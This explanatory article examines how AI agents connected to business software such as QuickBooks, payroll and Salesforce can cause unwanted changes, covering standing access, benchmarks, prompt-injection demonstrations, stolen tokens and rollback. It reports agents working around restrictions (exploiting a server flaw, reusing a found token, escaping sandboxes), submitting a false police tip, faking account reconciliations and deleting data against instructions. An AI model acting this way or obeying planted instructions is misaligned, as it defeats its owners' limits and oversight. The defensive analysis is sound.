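An agent may spend only a few minutes a week chasing invoices, but it usually keeps its access all week. Security specialists call this standing access. In QuickBooks, a refresh token lasts 100 days, and each use restarts the count, according to OvalEdge's *QuickBooks Online*. A weekly task therefore keeps renewing the agent's access. If the firm drops the task but forgets to disconnect the agent, the access lasts about three more months.

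Agents commonly seem to have more access than their tasks require. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms by 1Password, which sells password and access management. 40% of the developers surveyed gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets. Abandoned pilots add to the problem. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that companies surveyed by the security company Cequence and the research firm EMA had paused or dropped 31% of their agent pilots, many of which left working credentials behind.

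Cutting off an agent requires both stopping it and revoking its access. OpenAI warns in its guide that ending a task may leave another service with a valid token, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. If the office manager had caught the agent changing records over the weekend, closing the chat would not have been enough to cut it off.

### The Delinea surveys

*The AI Enforcement Gap* (Delinea, 29 September 2026) is one of the more detailed surveys of agents' access. It covered 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 staff. Delinea sells software that controls what people, programs and AI agents can access, and the report recommends controls of this kind.

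| What the IT and security leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The organisation has a formal policy on which data AI may access | 99.7% |
| An AI tool or agent went beyond its intended scope with sensitive data in the past year | 87% |
| The organisation checks AI access against its policy in real time | 51% |
| Detecting the latest such incident took a day or longer | 55% |
| The organisation has no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ends | 42% |
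| They can always trace sensitive access to the person who authorised it | 36% |

The 87% includes suspected incidents. Clubic gives the confirmed share as three quarters of that group, which would be about 65% of all the leaders. The question covered AI "tools" as well as agents, so a chatbot that showed someone the wrong file could count. An agent can also exceed its intended scope without breaking through a technical limit. In half of cases, according to Clubic, the company let the agent act with the rights of whoever launched it, so it could go far beyond its task without the application refusing any requests.

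Delinea (2026) published a second survey on 27 October that deals more directly with business software. It covered 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and UK, 879 of whom used AI in critical business applications. Of those users, 84% reported at least one AI-related problem in the past year, such as an incorrect transaction or an action nobody could explain. But only 35% had agents that perform actions, so at least half of the organisations with a problem had no such agent. Some respondents also reported agents that kept running after the person who deployed them had left the company.

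In a smaller survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, most of the 228 IT and security professionals agreed that agents often get more access than their tasks need, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026). Yet 57% were moderately or highly confident that their own organisation's agents had appropriate access. Excess access seems likely to be widespread in large companies, though none of these surveys measured it directly or covered firms with ten staff.

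### Narrowing the gap

The ten-person firm could start by creating an account with a restricted role for receivables work, with rights to read invoices and send reminders, and connecting the agent through that account. NetSuite advises this, and the application then enforces the limit regardless of what the model generates. However, a firm with several workflows needs several roles, and someone has to revise them whenever the work changes. This approach also fails where only an administrator can connect an app.

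Read-only access by default would prevent most of the damage that concerns the office manager, since an agent that cannot write cannot change a credit limit. Where the scope does not distinguish reading from writing, the tools have to impose the restriction. Intuit's MCP server has switches for this, but Glama's *QuickBooks Online MCP Server* shows that they are off unless someone sets them. `QUICKBOOKS_DISABLE_WRITE` removes only the tools that create records. Updating and deleting have separate switches, so setting only the first does not make the connection read-only.

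Another option is a ready-made set of tools for one kind of work. Workato's *QuickBooks Online Billing and AR MCP server* can only list, view, create and send invoices, which is much closer to the task than 145 tools. But an agent that can only read may still leak what it reads, and one that has to send reminders needs permission to do more than read.

Caps limit the size of a mistake. HubSpot's connector can create or update at most 10 records at a time, which makes it harder to ruin a whole customer list in one step. But an agent can send many requests in a row, and setting the wrong credit limit took only one request. Caps also have to cover all the agents on a task together. Zhou and Zhang describe two purchasing agents that each keep to a limit of one item but together buy two, when the user wanted one.

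Short-lived tokens deal with standing access. In OpenAI's design, each user request creates a task token that records the task's purpose and permitted scope. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower credentials that work for one application and soon expire. But expiry causes problems when nobody keeps track of the agents. One network administrator told 1Password that an agent with an expired credential had caused a major outage, and that finding the cause "took forever".

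An extension to OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests, which the IETF published as RFC 9396 in 2023, addresses the coarseness of scopes. Instead of asking for a broad label such as "accounting", a program sends a structured description of what it wants to do. For the overdue invoices, it might look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "invoice_reminder",
    "locations": ["https://accounting.example.com"],
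    "actions": ["read_invoice", "send_reminder"],
    "minimum_days_overdue": 14
  }
]
```

The user would approve these details, and the token would contain or reference them. The standard defines the format, but each application vendor has to define and enforce its own types and fields. Intuit's list of scopes has nothing this precise, so a customer cannot request it.

The remaining approach is to check every tool call before it reaches the application. Zhou and Zhang survey several research systems that do this. Progent tests each call and its values against a policy and requires approval to expand the policy. ToolFence also checks where sensitive values came from, so it could refuse an account number the agent had copied from an email. A simpler version is available now. HubSpot recommends setting its write tools in Claude to "Needs Approval" instead of "Always allow", though the approver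 then has to read every request carefully.

Automatic checks depend on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool might start forwarding data to an outside service while keeping the same name and inputs, and a check based on the old description would let it through. Checking each call separately can also miss harm caused by a combination of calls. It is hard to judge how many companies use such checks, because survey results differ. Cequence and EMA found that 34% of organisations evaluate an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action, while Delinea's survey found 51% for a similar question.

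### Turning a request into a rule

These remedies all require someone to say what the task permits. "Chase the overdue invoices" is clear enough for a colleague, but an application can only enforce rules it can check, such as rules about the account making the request, the operation, the record and the values. Somebody has to decide how late an invoice must be, who at the customer's firm may get the reminder, and whether the agent may correct a wrong due date or offer payment in instalments. The office manager may not have thought about these questions until a case comes up.

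A rule may also depend on facts stored in another system. Leaving disputed invoices alone would be a sensible rule, for example, but QuickBooks cannot apply it to an invoice if the dispute is recorded only in an email in HubSpot.

What a task needs also depends on how the agent decides to do it. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, and the other sends a larger set of data to an outside service. Every permission in the second plan may be essential to that plan, although the task could do without it. They suggest that an agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough and satisfies

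*A(π) ⊆ G*

where *A(π)* is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires and *G* is the set the user has already granted. Only if no such plan exists should the agent ask for more. So a system that trims permissions to fit the agent's first plan can still grant far too much.

The system can then grant more than a correct policy allows. In another of their examples, a user allows an agent to send one approved summary to one person, Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the system turns it into a token that permits sending any mail. The mail service checks the token properly, yet would deliver anything to anyone. To prevent this, the tokens and checks must allow only effects that the user's policy allows. Software can verify this only when both the policy and the tools' effects are specified precisely enough, and ordinary requests are not.

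Some research systems use a language model to write the rules or to pick the scopes that best match a request. This saves work, but if the model misunderstands the request, the application will enforce the wrong rule. Zhou and Zhang propose granting authority in stages instead. The agent would first get permission only to read data, then ask for the permissions its plan requires. For the overdue invoices, it could read the accounts, show the office manager a list of 12 customers and ask to send those 12 reminders. The office manager can judge that list far more easily than a scope called "accounting". In QuickBooks, though, limiting the agent to reading would depend on the connector's tools and settings, because the accounting scope also permits changes.

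## Why an authorised agent makes a change nobody wanted

Suppose the office manager establishes that the agent entered the wrong bank details in payroll, using a valid token with enough scope. The reason is still unclear. The agent may have made a mistake, worked around an obstacle in a way nobody had approved, or followed an instruction that an outsider had planted in something it read. The payroll log entry would look the same in each case.

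At least three explanations fit what the office manager can see. The employee may really have emailed a new account number, but the agent copied a different one from further down the thread. Or the employee's bank details may have been missing, which held up the pay run, so the agent used a number from an old expense claim. Or a message in the shared inbox that looked like a question about a payslip may have contained a sentence telling the agent to replace the number.

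The remedies differ, so the firm needs to know which of these happened. If the office manager mistakes a planted instruction for carelessness and only corrects the number, the message stays in the inbox and the agent may read it again next weekend.

### How often agents get business tasks wrong

Many tests of agents measure only whether the task got done. Zhou and Zhang point out that finishing a task does not show that the agent stayed within the user's delegated authority. An agent that corrects an employee's address but also overwrites the bank details would pass a test that checks only the address. Tests that also count broken rules and unwanted changes are more useful here.

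*CRMArena-Pro*, a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues at the customer-record software company Salesforce, tests agents on 19 kinds of sales, service and pricing work in a Salesforce system filled with invented data. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the whole request came in one message, but only about 35% when they had to ask a simulated user for missing details. Following a set workflow was the easiest kind of work, and the best agents got more than 83% of those tasks right. The agents almost never protected confidential data unless the prompt told them to, and that instruction often made them worse at the task. These failure rates don't measure how often agents make wrong changes, because most of the tasks require an answer drawn from the records rather than a change to them.

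*ST-WebAgentBench*, by Levy and colleagues at IBM, comes closer to measuring those. It has 222 tasks in web applications, including a customer-records system called SuiteCRM, and attaches policies to each task, such as asking the user before an irreversible step. An agent gets credit for "completion under policy" only if it finishes the task and breaks none of the policies. For the three agents tested, this score averaged less than two-thirds of the ordinary completion rate, so more than a third of the completed tasks involved at least one policy breach.

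A larger test from 2026, ServiceNow's *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, simulates a company with 164 database tables and 512 tools, and includes 1,150 tasks in areas such as customer service and human resources. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 14 models, succeeded on 37.4% of them. The test also includes tasks that an agent should decline because it cannot carry them out properly. The best model declined only 53.9% of these, and an agent that attempts one anyway can make unwanted changes.

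Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.5, so a current agent probably fails much less often. But a higher completion rate does not necessarily mean fewer breaches, so a buyer should ask a vendor for both the completion rate and the breach rate.

Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose preparing payroll takes 18 steps, each of which succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 18 succeed is

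*0.98^18 ≈ 0.70*

A weekly task would then fail at one or more steps in about 16 weeks of the year. To complete all 18 steps 99% of the time, the agent would need to be about 99.94% reliable at each step.

Real steps are not independent, so the true odds can be better or worse than the formula suggests. An agent may notice its own error, or the application may reject an account number with too few digits. But if the agent picks the wrong employee at the third step, it may check everything afterwards against the wrong record and find no discrepancy. Many failures stop the task before they do lasting harm, but a wrong account number in the right format passes every check the application makes.

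In its 2025 experiment *AccountingBench*, the accounting software company Penrose tested how such errors build up. Models closed the books of a real software business month by month for a year, with each month's errors carried into the next. The best models stayed above 95% accuracy for the first several months and then got steadily worse. When the books did not match the bank balance, some models got past the check by bringing in unrelated transactions to make the totals agree.

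### Getting round an obstacle

Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping as it should. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), most of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) are of this kind. They all involved real websites, some belonging to US government agencies.

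Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases in which Claude models got around restrictions. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and finish its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 found that a state agency's public dashboard gives every visitor an access token, and used one to query a database without paying the agency's fee. Several models used link-shortening services to get past a length limit that Anthropic had placed on their web tools as a security measure.

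The dashboard case is the most relevant to an office because it happened while an Anthropic researcher was using Claude for work, not during a test. The model found a working credential, so it did not have to break into anything, and used it for something the agency had not meant to allow. The coding agent at PocketOS did much the same before it deleted the company's database.

Some of the other cases look more like mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An agent could easily make the same error on a payroll screen. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

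The false police tip is harder to classify. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that Claude was producing sample content and did not mean to deceive anyone. On that reading, Claude treated a real form as an exercise, and a gap in its instructions meant there was no restriction to get round.

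The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and on 7 October told the police, who had not known about the incident. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the department calling the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Claude had left the optional name and contact fields blank, so the form did not identify the sender as software.

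An agent vendor can miss incidents even though it has the full transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four serious cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of them. It found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million. A small firm checking what its agent did has far less to search, but it usually has no transcripts from the vendor and nobody whose job is to read them.

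Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the October cases minimal, but it has cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, had already raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because the earlier security incidents had made the company less certain.

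### What a test of escapes says about an office

In November, Anthropic published figures for a related behaviour. It put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a test environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox:

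| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% |

The 3.1% figure is not the chance that an office agent will misuse a password. The test exaggerates the problem in one respect, because most of the scenarios forced the model to choose between failing and escaping, while an office agent can usually ask the owner. But it may also understate the problem. An office agent may not need to escape from anything to find passwords, because they turn up in emails and spreadsheets it is allowed to read. The models may also have behaved better because they suspected a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than earlier Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

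The comparison between models is more informative than any single figure. The rate fell by more than 90% from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2, so the tendency varies greatly between versions. A firm that leaves an old model running a scheduled workflow may be using one that is much worse in this respect than a newer version.

In the ten-person firm, the most likely obstacle is that Gusto's official connector has no tool for changing an employee's bank account number. The agent should then report that it cannot make the change. A persistent agent might look for another route, and would find one if the office manager had also connected Composio's toolkit or left a browser logged in to payroll. Telling the agent to stop when blocked will help, but removing the second route is more reliable. OpenAI recommends that an agent pause and ask for approval when a legitimate task turns out to exceed its original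 scope. It also suggests judging a deployment by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing the agent can do before someone or something else has to make a decision. Here that would be changing the bank account, and possibly having a month's wages sent to it.

### When the cause is disputed

Even detailed records may not settle why an agent did something. In November 2026 Jake Kozloski, the head of the matchmaking company Keeper, accused Claude of sabotage for discarding members' preferences about skin tone. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) gives Kozloski's timeline, which an engineer assembled from Claude's work logs, staff chat and code history. Keeper's machine-learning lead had said to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy, and Claude agreed. An hour later one of Claude's helper agents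 shelved ethnicity as a "protected trait", and another then shelved skin tone too. A reviewing agent said a person should decide, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages work. Kozloski's evidence also has weaknesses. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, a rival model, found the changes after Kozloski asked it to look for sabotage, and it also summarised the timeline. Clumsy code explains part of the loss, because the same rule threw out preferences about features that Keeper's matching model does not track, such as freckles. On this evidence, one helper most likely made a doubtful judgement, which later agents treated as a rule. That would be an error rather than sabotage, though it directly contradicted an instruction.

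An agent may also act on a motivation of its own, against the user's instructions, which Anthropic calls "agentic misalignment". Anthropic's case studies of such failures include an agent altering records, but they come from test scenarios. A mistake or a planted instruction is a much more likely explanation for a wrong account number in a small firm's payroll.

### Instructions in an invoice or a customer's message

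A language model receives the owner's request, the workflow's instructions and the contents of every email it opens, all as text. It has to distinguish the instructions from the material it is only meant to work on. Prompt injection works by getting the model to treat some of that material as instructions.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to enter a supplier's invoice in the books, and the invoice contains a sentence telling AI software to update a payee's bank details. If the agent complies, it sends the change with the owner's token, and the application accepts it. Surapani and colleagues treat this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, as a way round authorisation, because untrusted content gains the user's authority. They point out that strangers can reach the agent through the same inbox it needs permission to read.

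Ordinary payment fraud can look very similar to an injection. Someone who poses as an employee and writes "I have changed banks, please use this account" is giving false information to whoever handles the request, and both people and agents fall for it. In an injection, the agent takes on a new task because of something it read while doing another. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between supplying facts for a decision and having the authority to approve it, which helps with both problems. The employee's email may be evidence of a new account number, but it cannot also authorise the change.

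Noma Security, which sells AI security products, demonstrated an injection in a business application in 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. Salesforce's customers can put a form on their websites that turns each inquiry into a sales lead. Noma's researchers wrote instructions into one of the form's free-text fields. When an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, to deal with the lead, the agent followed the planted instructions as well as the employee's request. It sent customer data to an outside address that Salesforce's settings still trusted. In September 2025 Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents.

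ForcedLeak exposed records without changing any. In November 2025, another security company, AppOmni, showed that injection can both expose and change records in ServiceNow, a system for managing companies' internal requests. Text that a junior user had left in a record could lead one agent to enlist a more powerful one, which could then alter records with the rights of whichever employee had started the task. Both were demonstrations by researchers, so they show what was possible but not how often criminals use such attacks.

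### How well the defences work

Agent vendors train their models to ignore planted instructions and add filters to detect them. When Anthropic tested its browser agent in August 2025, on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack, planted instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November 2025 it had reduced the rate to about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that could adapt its attempts. Anthropic said even 1% was a meaningful risk, and an outsider whose first attempt fails can try again by sending another invoice.

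Test results depend heavily on whether the attacker can adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A vendor's low attack success rate therefore means little if the test used only a fixed list of known attacks.

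Another approach limits the harm that planted text can do if it fools a model. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025. One model plans the steps from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted material but cannot call tools. Ordinary software tracks where each value came from and applies fixed rules before passing it to a tool. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in email, banking and travel, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

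With such a design, the question about the payslip could not have changed the bank details. The agent would have planned only to read the message and draft an answer, and nothing in the message could have added a step. The design would help less if the owner had asked the agent to process bank changes that arrive by email, because entering the emailed number, even a false one, would then be part of the task. A rule could still refuse any account number that comes from an email, and ToolFence can apply such a rule because it checks where values come from.

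These figures are all at least a year old, and newer models probably resist injection better, but OpenAI's advice does not depend on the exact rate. OpenAI says a second model that reviews the agent's actions can help spot doubtful cases, but should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. Whoever reviews an important action should also see its proposed effect, the record affected and the destination, because the name of a familiar service is too little information. In payroll, that would mean showing the employee's name with the old and new account numbers. The office manager could then phone the employee on a number the firm already had, which would catch the error whether the agent had misread an email, guessed at missing information or followed a planted instruction.

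### Stolen tokens

An outsider who steals a connector's token can use its access without misleading the agent. Drift, a chat agent for company websites, belongs to the sales software vendor Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to their Salesforce records, and Salesloft held the tokens. In August 2025, Google's threat researchers reported that an attacker had used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. The campaign affected more than 700 organisations.

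Salesloft's investigation found that the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Much of the exported data was ordinary business records, which the attacker searched for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August.

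The attacker used valid tokens belonging to an integration that Salesforce customers had approved. The attack did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce or involve Drift's language model. The attacker deleted some of the export jobs, but the logs survived. Google published network addresses and program names that customers could look for in those logs. Customers needed these details because the integration's name alone would not have raised suspicion.

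The Drift attacker copied data, but a stolen token that permits writing could also change it. If someone had stolen the payroll token in the ten-person firm, the office manager's name would appear beside the new bank details, just as it would after a mistake by the agent. The agent vendor might have no record of a matching task, which would be a strong sign of theft. Tokens that expire quickly, or that work only from the agent vendor's servers, might have prevented the change, but better defences against prompt injection would not have. The office manager would have to revoke the token to stop the thief, because switching off the agent would not be enough.

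## When permitted steps combine into a forbidden result

An agent can cause a loss through steps that every application permits, so the record may not contain a wrong step, unlike after a mistake, a planted instruction or a stolen token. Accountants have long guarded against this risk from employees through segregation of duties, the rule that no one party may request, approve and carry out the same transaction. An employee who can add a supplier, approve its invoices and pay them can invent a company and send it money. If three people each do one of those jobs, all three must collude to commit the fraud, and an honest mistake has to get past two other people.

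### Three applications and one agent

Suppose a firm keeps its supplier list in a purchasing application, approves invoices in an accounting application and releases payments from a third. Each has its own rule against conflicting permissions. In the purchasing application, whoever adds a supplier cannot approve orders from it. In the accounting application, whoever enters an invoice cannot approve it. In the payment application, whoever drafts a payment cannot release it. Scanning software enters the invoices and another integration drafts the payments. An AI agent adds suppliers, approves invoices and releases payments, so it breaks none of the three rules.

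Now an invoice arrives from a company the firm has never dealt with. The agent adds the company as a supplier because it cannot process the invoice otherwise. It approves the invoice, which looks complete, and releases the payment on the due date. No application blocks these steps, because each is permitted, and nobody has checked whether the firm ordered anything. PYMNTS, a payments news site, argued in October 2026 that this kind of authority is a bigger risk in finance agents than invented figures.

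Dividing the work among several agents does not necessarily prevent this. Acciarri and Sullivan describe an unnamed technology company, possibly an illustrative one, with a separate agent in each of four systems. When a deal closed in Salesforce, the Oracle agent posted the revenue before the related costs were fully visible. The SAP agent bought outside services to fulfil the contract, and the Workday agent raised the salesperson's commission. Every agent passed its access review. After nine months, a manual analysis of profit margins showed 87 deals on which the company had paid more in commission than it earned.

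No agent in that case held conflicting permissions. The problem was in the handoffs, because no agent or person was responsible for checking whether a deal still made money. Irina Berkon, a finance chief quoted in The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, adds that several agents may not provide independent oversight if they share the same permissions or weaknesses. Two agents built on the same model might misread an invoice in the same way.

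An agent can also contribute to a forbidden result when it has no access to something sensitive but can grant that access to others. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) calls this gatekeeping. For example, an agent that cannot release payments but can add users to the payment application belongs in the same review as one that can release them.

Small firms often cannot separate duties even among people. The office manager in the ten-person firm already has administrator rights everywhere, so the firm relies on that person's honesty and perhaps on the owner reading the bank statement. The same weakness is more dangerous with an agent, because the agent acts quickly and is exposed to emails from strangers.

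### How many combinations nobody reviews

A little arithmetic shows how much a review of one application at a time leaves out. Suppose an agent has five write powers, such as "add a supplier" or "change bank details", in each of four applications. That makes 20 powers, and the number of pairs is

*20 × 19 / 2 = 190*

A review of one application with five powers covers the 10 pairs among those powers (5 × 4 / 2). Separate reviews of four such applications cover 40 of the 190 possible pairs. The other 150, or 79%, combine powers from two applications, so no single-application review covers them.

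More generally, with *m* applications and *k* powers in each, the share of pairs that these reviews cover is

*(k − 1) / (mk − 1)*

A fifth application would cut the share from 21% to about 17%. Coverage is far worse for the supplier example, which needs three powers rather than two. Twenty powers make 1,140 groups of three, and only 40 of them fall within one application.

Most of these combinations are harmless, such as permission to edit a customer's phone number combined with permission to approve holidays. The count of unexamined combinations therefore overstates how many are dangerous. Someone in a small firm could review 150 pairs in an afternoon. A company with ten applications and 50 write permissions in each would have 124,750 pairs, so it would do better to start from the losses it fears and work back to the permissions that could cause them.

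For the ten-person firm, an obvious pair of steps to look for would be changing an employee's bank details and submitting the pay run. Another is raising a credit limit and creating invoices, which together let a customer run up more debt than the firm agreed to risk.

### When the agent combines information

Data can pass through separate checks in the same way. Suppose the owner asks the agent to prepare for a contract renewal and record what it costs to serve the customer. The agent reads the account manager's salary in payroll, works out an hourly cost and writes it in a note on the customer's record. The payroll application checks whether the agent may read salaries, and the customer records application checks whether it may write notes. Both checks pass, but neither covers moving salary information from one application to the other.

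Sales staff who can open the customer's record can now read the salary figure, and they may not even have to open the record. In September 2026, tl;dv (2026), which sells meeting-notes software, put an invented word in a HubSpot note and searched for it through Claude. The search found the word once the request specified notes. A salary in a note could turn up just as easily when a colleague asks an agent about the customer.

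The agent can also reveal something that no application stores. For example, it might see a meeting with an employment lawyer, a change to one person's final pay date and the reassignment of that person's customers, and correctly infer that the firm is about to dismiss them. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, calls this aggregation inference and stresses that it needs no attacker. Perfect protection against prompt injection would not prevent it, because the agent would be doing what its user asked. Attackers can exploit the same weakness, though. Tallam cites a study in which requests were split into harmless-looking subtasks that broke policy when combined. This approach had a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios.

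Surapani and colleagues looked for a solution in 89 sources on agent authorisation and found none. They compared ten families of mechanisms against seven requirements. No family did better than "partial" on the requirement that a system limit an agent's cumulative use of information based on the original task. For every other requirement, at least one family achieved substantial coverage.

The gap exists partly because an access check normally covers one call at a time. A system that checked the whole task would need to record what the agent had already read and determine whether the next step, combined with that, would produce a forbidden result. The applications cannot do this because, according to Surapani and colleagues, components pass each other a credential and not a task.

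Even if a system had a description of the task, the limit would be hard to set, because ordinary requests rarely state a boundary that software can check. Database researchers dealt with a similar problem earlier, since a series of permitted statistical queries can expose one person's data. One remedy was to add random noise to the answers, which would be useless in a pay run, where the figures must be exact. People also buy agents largely to combine information from different places, so a strict limit would make the agents much less useful.

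Information-flow control comes closest to a remedy. It labels data by origin and restricts where labelled data can go, as CaMeL and ToolFence do. A rule could keep payroll data out of customer notes, for example. But the rule would apply to that kind of data regardless of the task, and labels become hard to maintain once a model has summarised several sources into a new sentence. A sentence such as "This account is expensive to staff" reveals something about salaries without containing a salary figure.

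Surapani and colleagues caution that their finding covers only the literature they reviewed, and two of them assigned the ratings. A vendor may have an unpublished solution, but a firm cannot currently expect to buy a standard product that detects when an agent's permitted steps combine into a forbidden result.

### Forbidding certain combinations

A cruder approach is to prevent one agent from holding certain permissions together. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes software that applies fixed rules to an agent's proposed permissions. In its example company, if those permissions include both reading the database and sending external email, the software removes the email permission. The aim is to avoid what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out.

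The same kind of rule could separate adding a supplier from releasing a payment, or reading salaries from writing customer notes. Applying it does not require understanding the task, so it is much easier to enforce than a limit on cumulative use.

But a person or tool has to check the agent's permissions in every application, and in a small firm those are spread over several vendors' settings pages. Two agents could also each hold one permission from a forbidden pair and pass messages to each other. Some legitimate tasks require both permissions. Chasing overdue invoices, for example, involves private accounts, incoming customer emails and outgoing reminders, which is the whole trifecta. A firm that wants an agent to do this has to accept the combination and control the outgoing step another way.

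### When a task stops halfway

A chain of permitted steps can also do harm if it stops partway. Suppose a customer returns some goods and the owner asks the agent to refund $1,800. The agent has to issue a credit note in the accounting application, send the refund through the payment application and update the customer's balance in the customer records. The credit note goes through, but the refund request times out.

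Within one database, a transaction can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Two-phase commit extends this to several systems. A coordinator asks each system to prepare its change and confirm that it can complete it, then tells them to go ahead only if all have confirmed. Every system must support the same procedure and hold its change ready until the others respond. Business applications from separate vendors generally don't offer agents such a procedure, so each change becomes final separately.

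The agent may not even be able to determine which steps have happened. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a step can take effect even when the agent receives an error message. The payment application may have sent the $1,800 but failed to return its reply. The customer may get two refunds if the agent tries again, or none if it gives up.

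The usual solution is to attach an identifier to each request so that the receiving application can recognise a repeat. The application has to store those identifiers, and the agent's software cannot add that feature from outside. Ordinary software repeats exactly the same request, but according to *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026), a language-model agent that resumes from an earlier point may write a slightly different one. The application might then treat the second refund as new.

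Synchronisation can spread the disagreement. Many firms copy balances from their accounting application into their customer records every night. If the refund never went out but the books show it as settled, the customer records will show the same by morning, and staff will tell the customer that the money has been sent. If someone corrects only the customer records, the next nightly copy may overwrite the correction.

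Security checks can cause the same problem. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that a correct refusal halfway through a task still fails the user it leaves stranded. An agent that confirmed all its permissions before the first step would avoid some of these cases, but this would not help if a payment application went offline between the second and third steps.

### Compensating entries and their limits

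Without a shared undo, the firm has to reverse each change separately. Accountants do this already. They usually leave a wrong entry in the books and add an opposite one, so that both remain visible. Software engineers have a similar method called a saga, which pairs every step with a compensating action. If a task has completed steps *s₁* to *sₖ* and the next one fails, the software runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

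*cₖ, cₖ₋₁, …, c₁*

In the refund example, the compensating action for the credit note would be an entry that restores the customer's debt. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that agents make sagas harder because they choose their steps as they go, so nobody can list every reversal in advance. An earlier system, SagaLLM, uses a language model to find the compensating action and the values it needs. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises this because the model can invent them, and the repair would then be a second error.

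Reversing an action is also a new operation, which needs its own permissions and can fail in different ways. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a research system for running agents that requires separate authorisation for reversals. Giving an agent permission to reverse its actions conflicts with the advice to give agents as few permissions as possible. HubSpot's connector lets an agent create a contact but not delete one, so an agent that creates 10 duplicates cannot clean them up. That is probably the right choice, since a person can merge duplicates and a deletion might be permanent, but the firm should know that a person will have to do the cleanup.

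Restoring an old value is not always correct. Suppose the agent raises a credit limit on Saturday, and on Sunday the owner sets a different limit after talking to the customer. An automatic reversal on Monday would erase the owner's decision. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem when several agents make overlapping changes, and says their reversals may need to be coordinated.

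Some steps cannot be reversed. The firm can apologize for a wrong email but cannot unsend it, and once a refund has reached the customer's bank, the firm can only ask for it back. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* argues that after an irreversible step the system owes the user a decision about what to do next. It also proposes storing the compensating actions in the agent's token, because another company's agent receives the token but not the original plan. It calls this idea "highly contestable".

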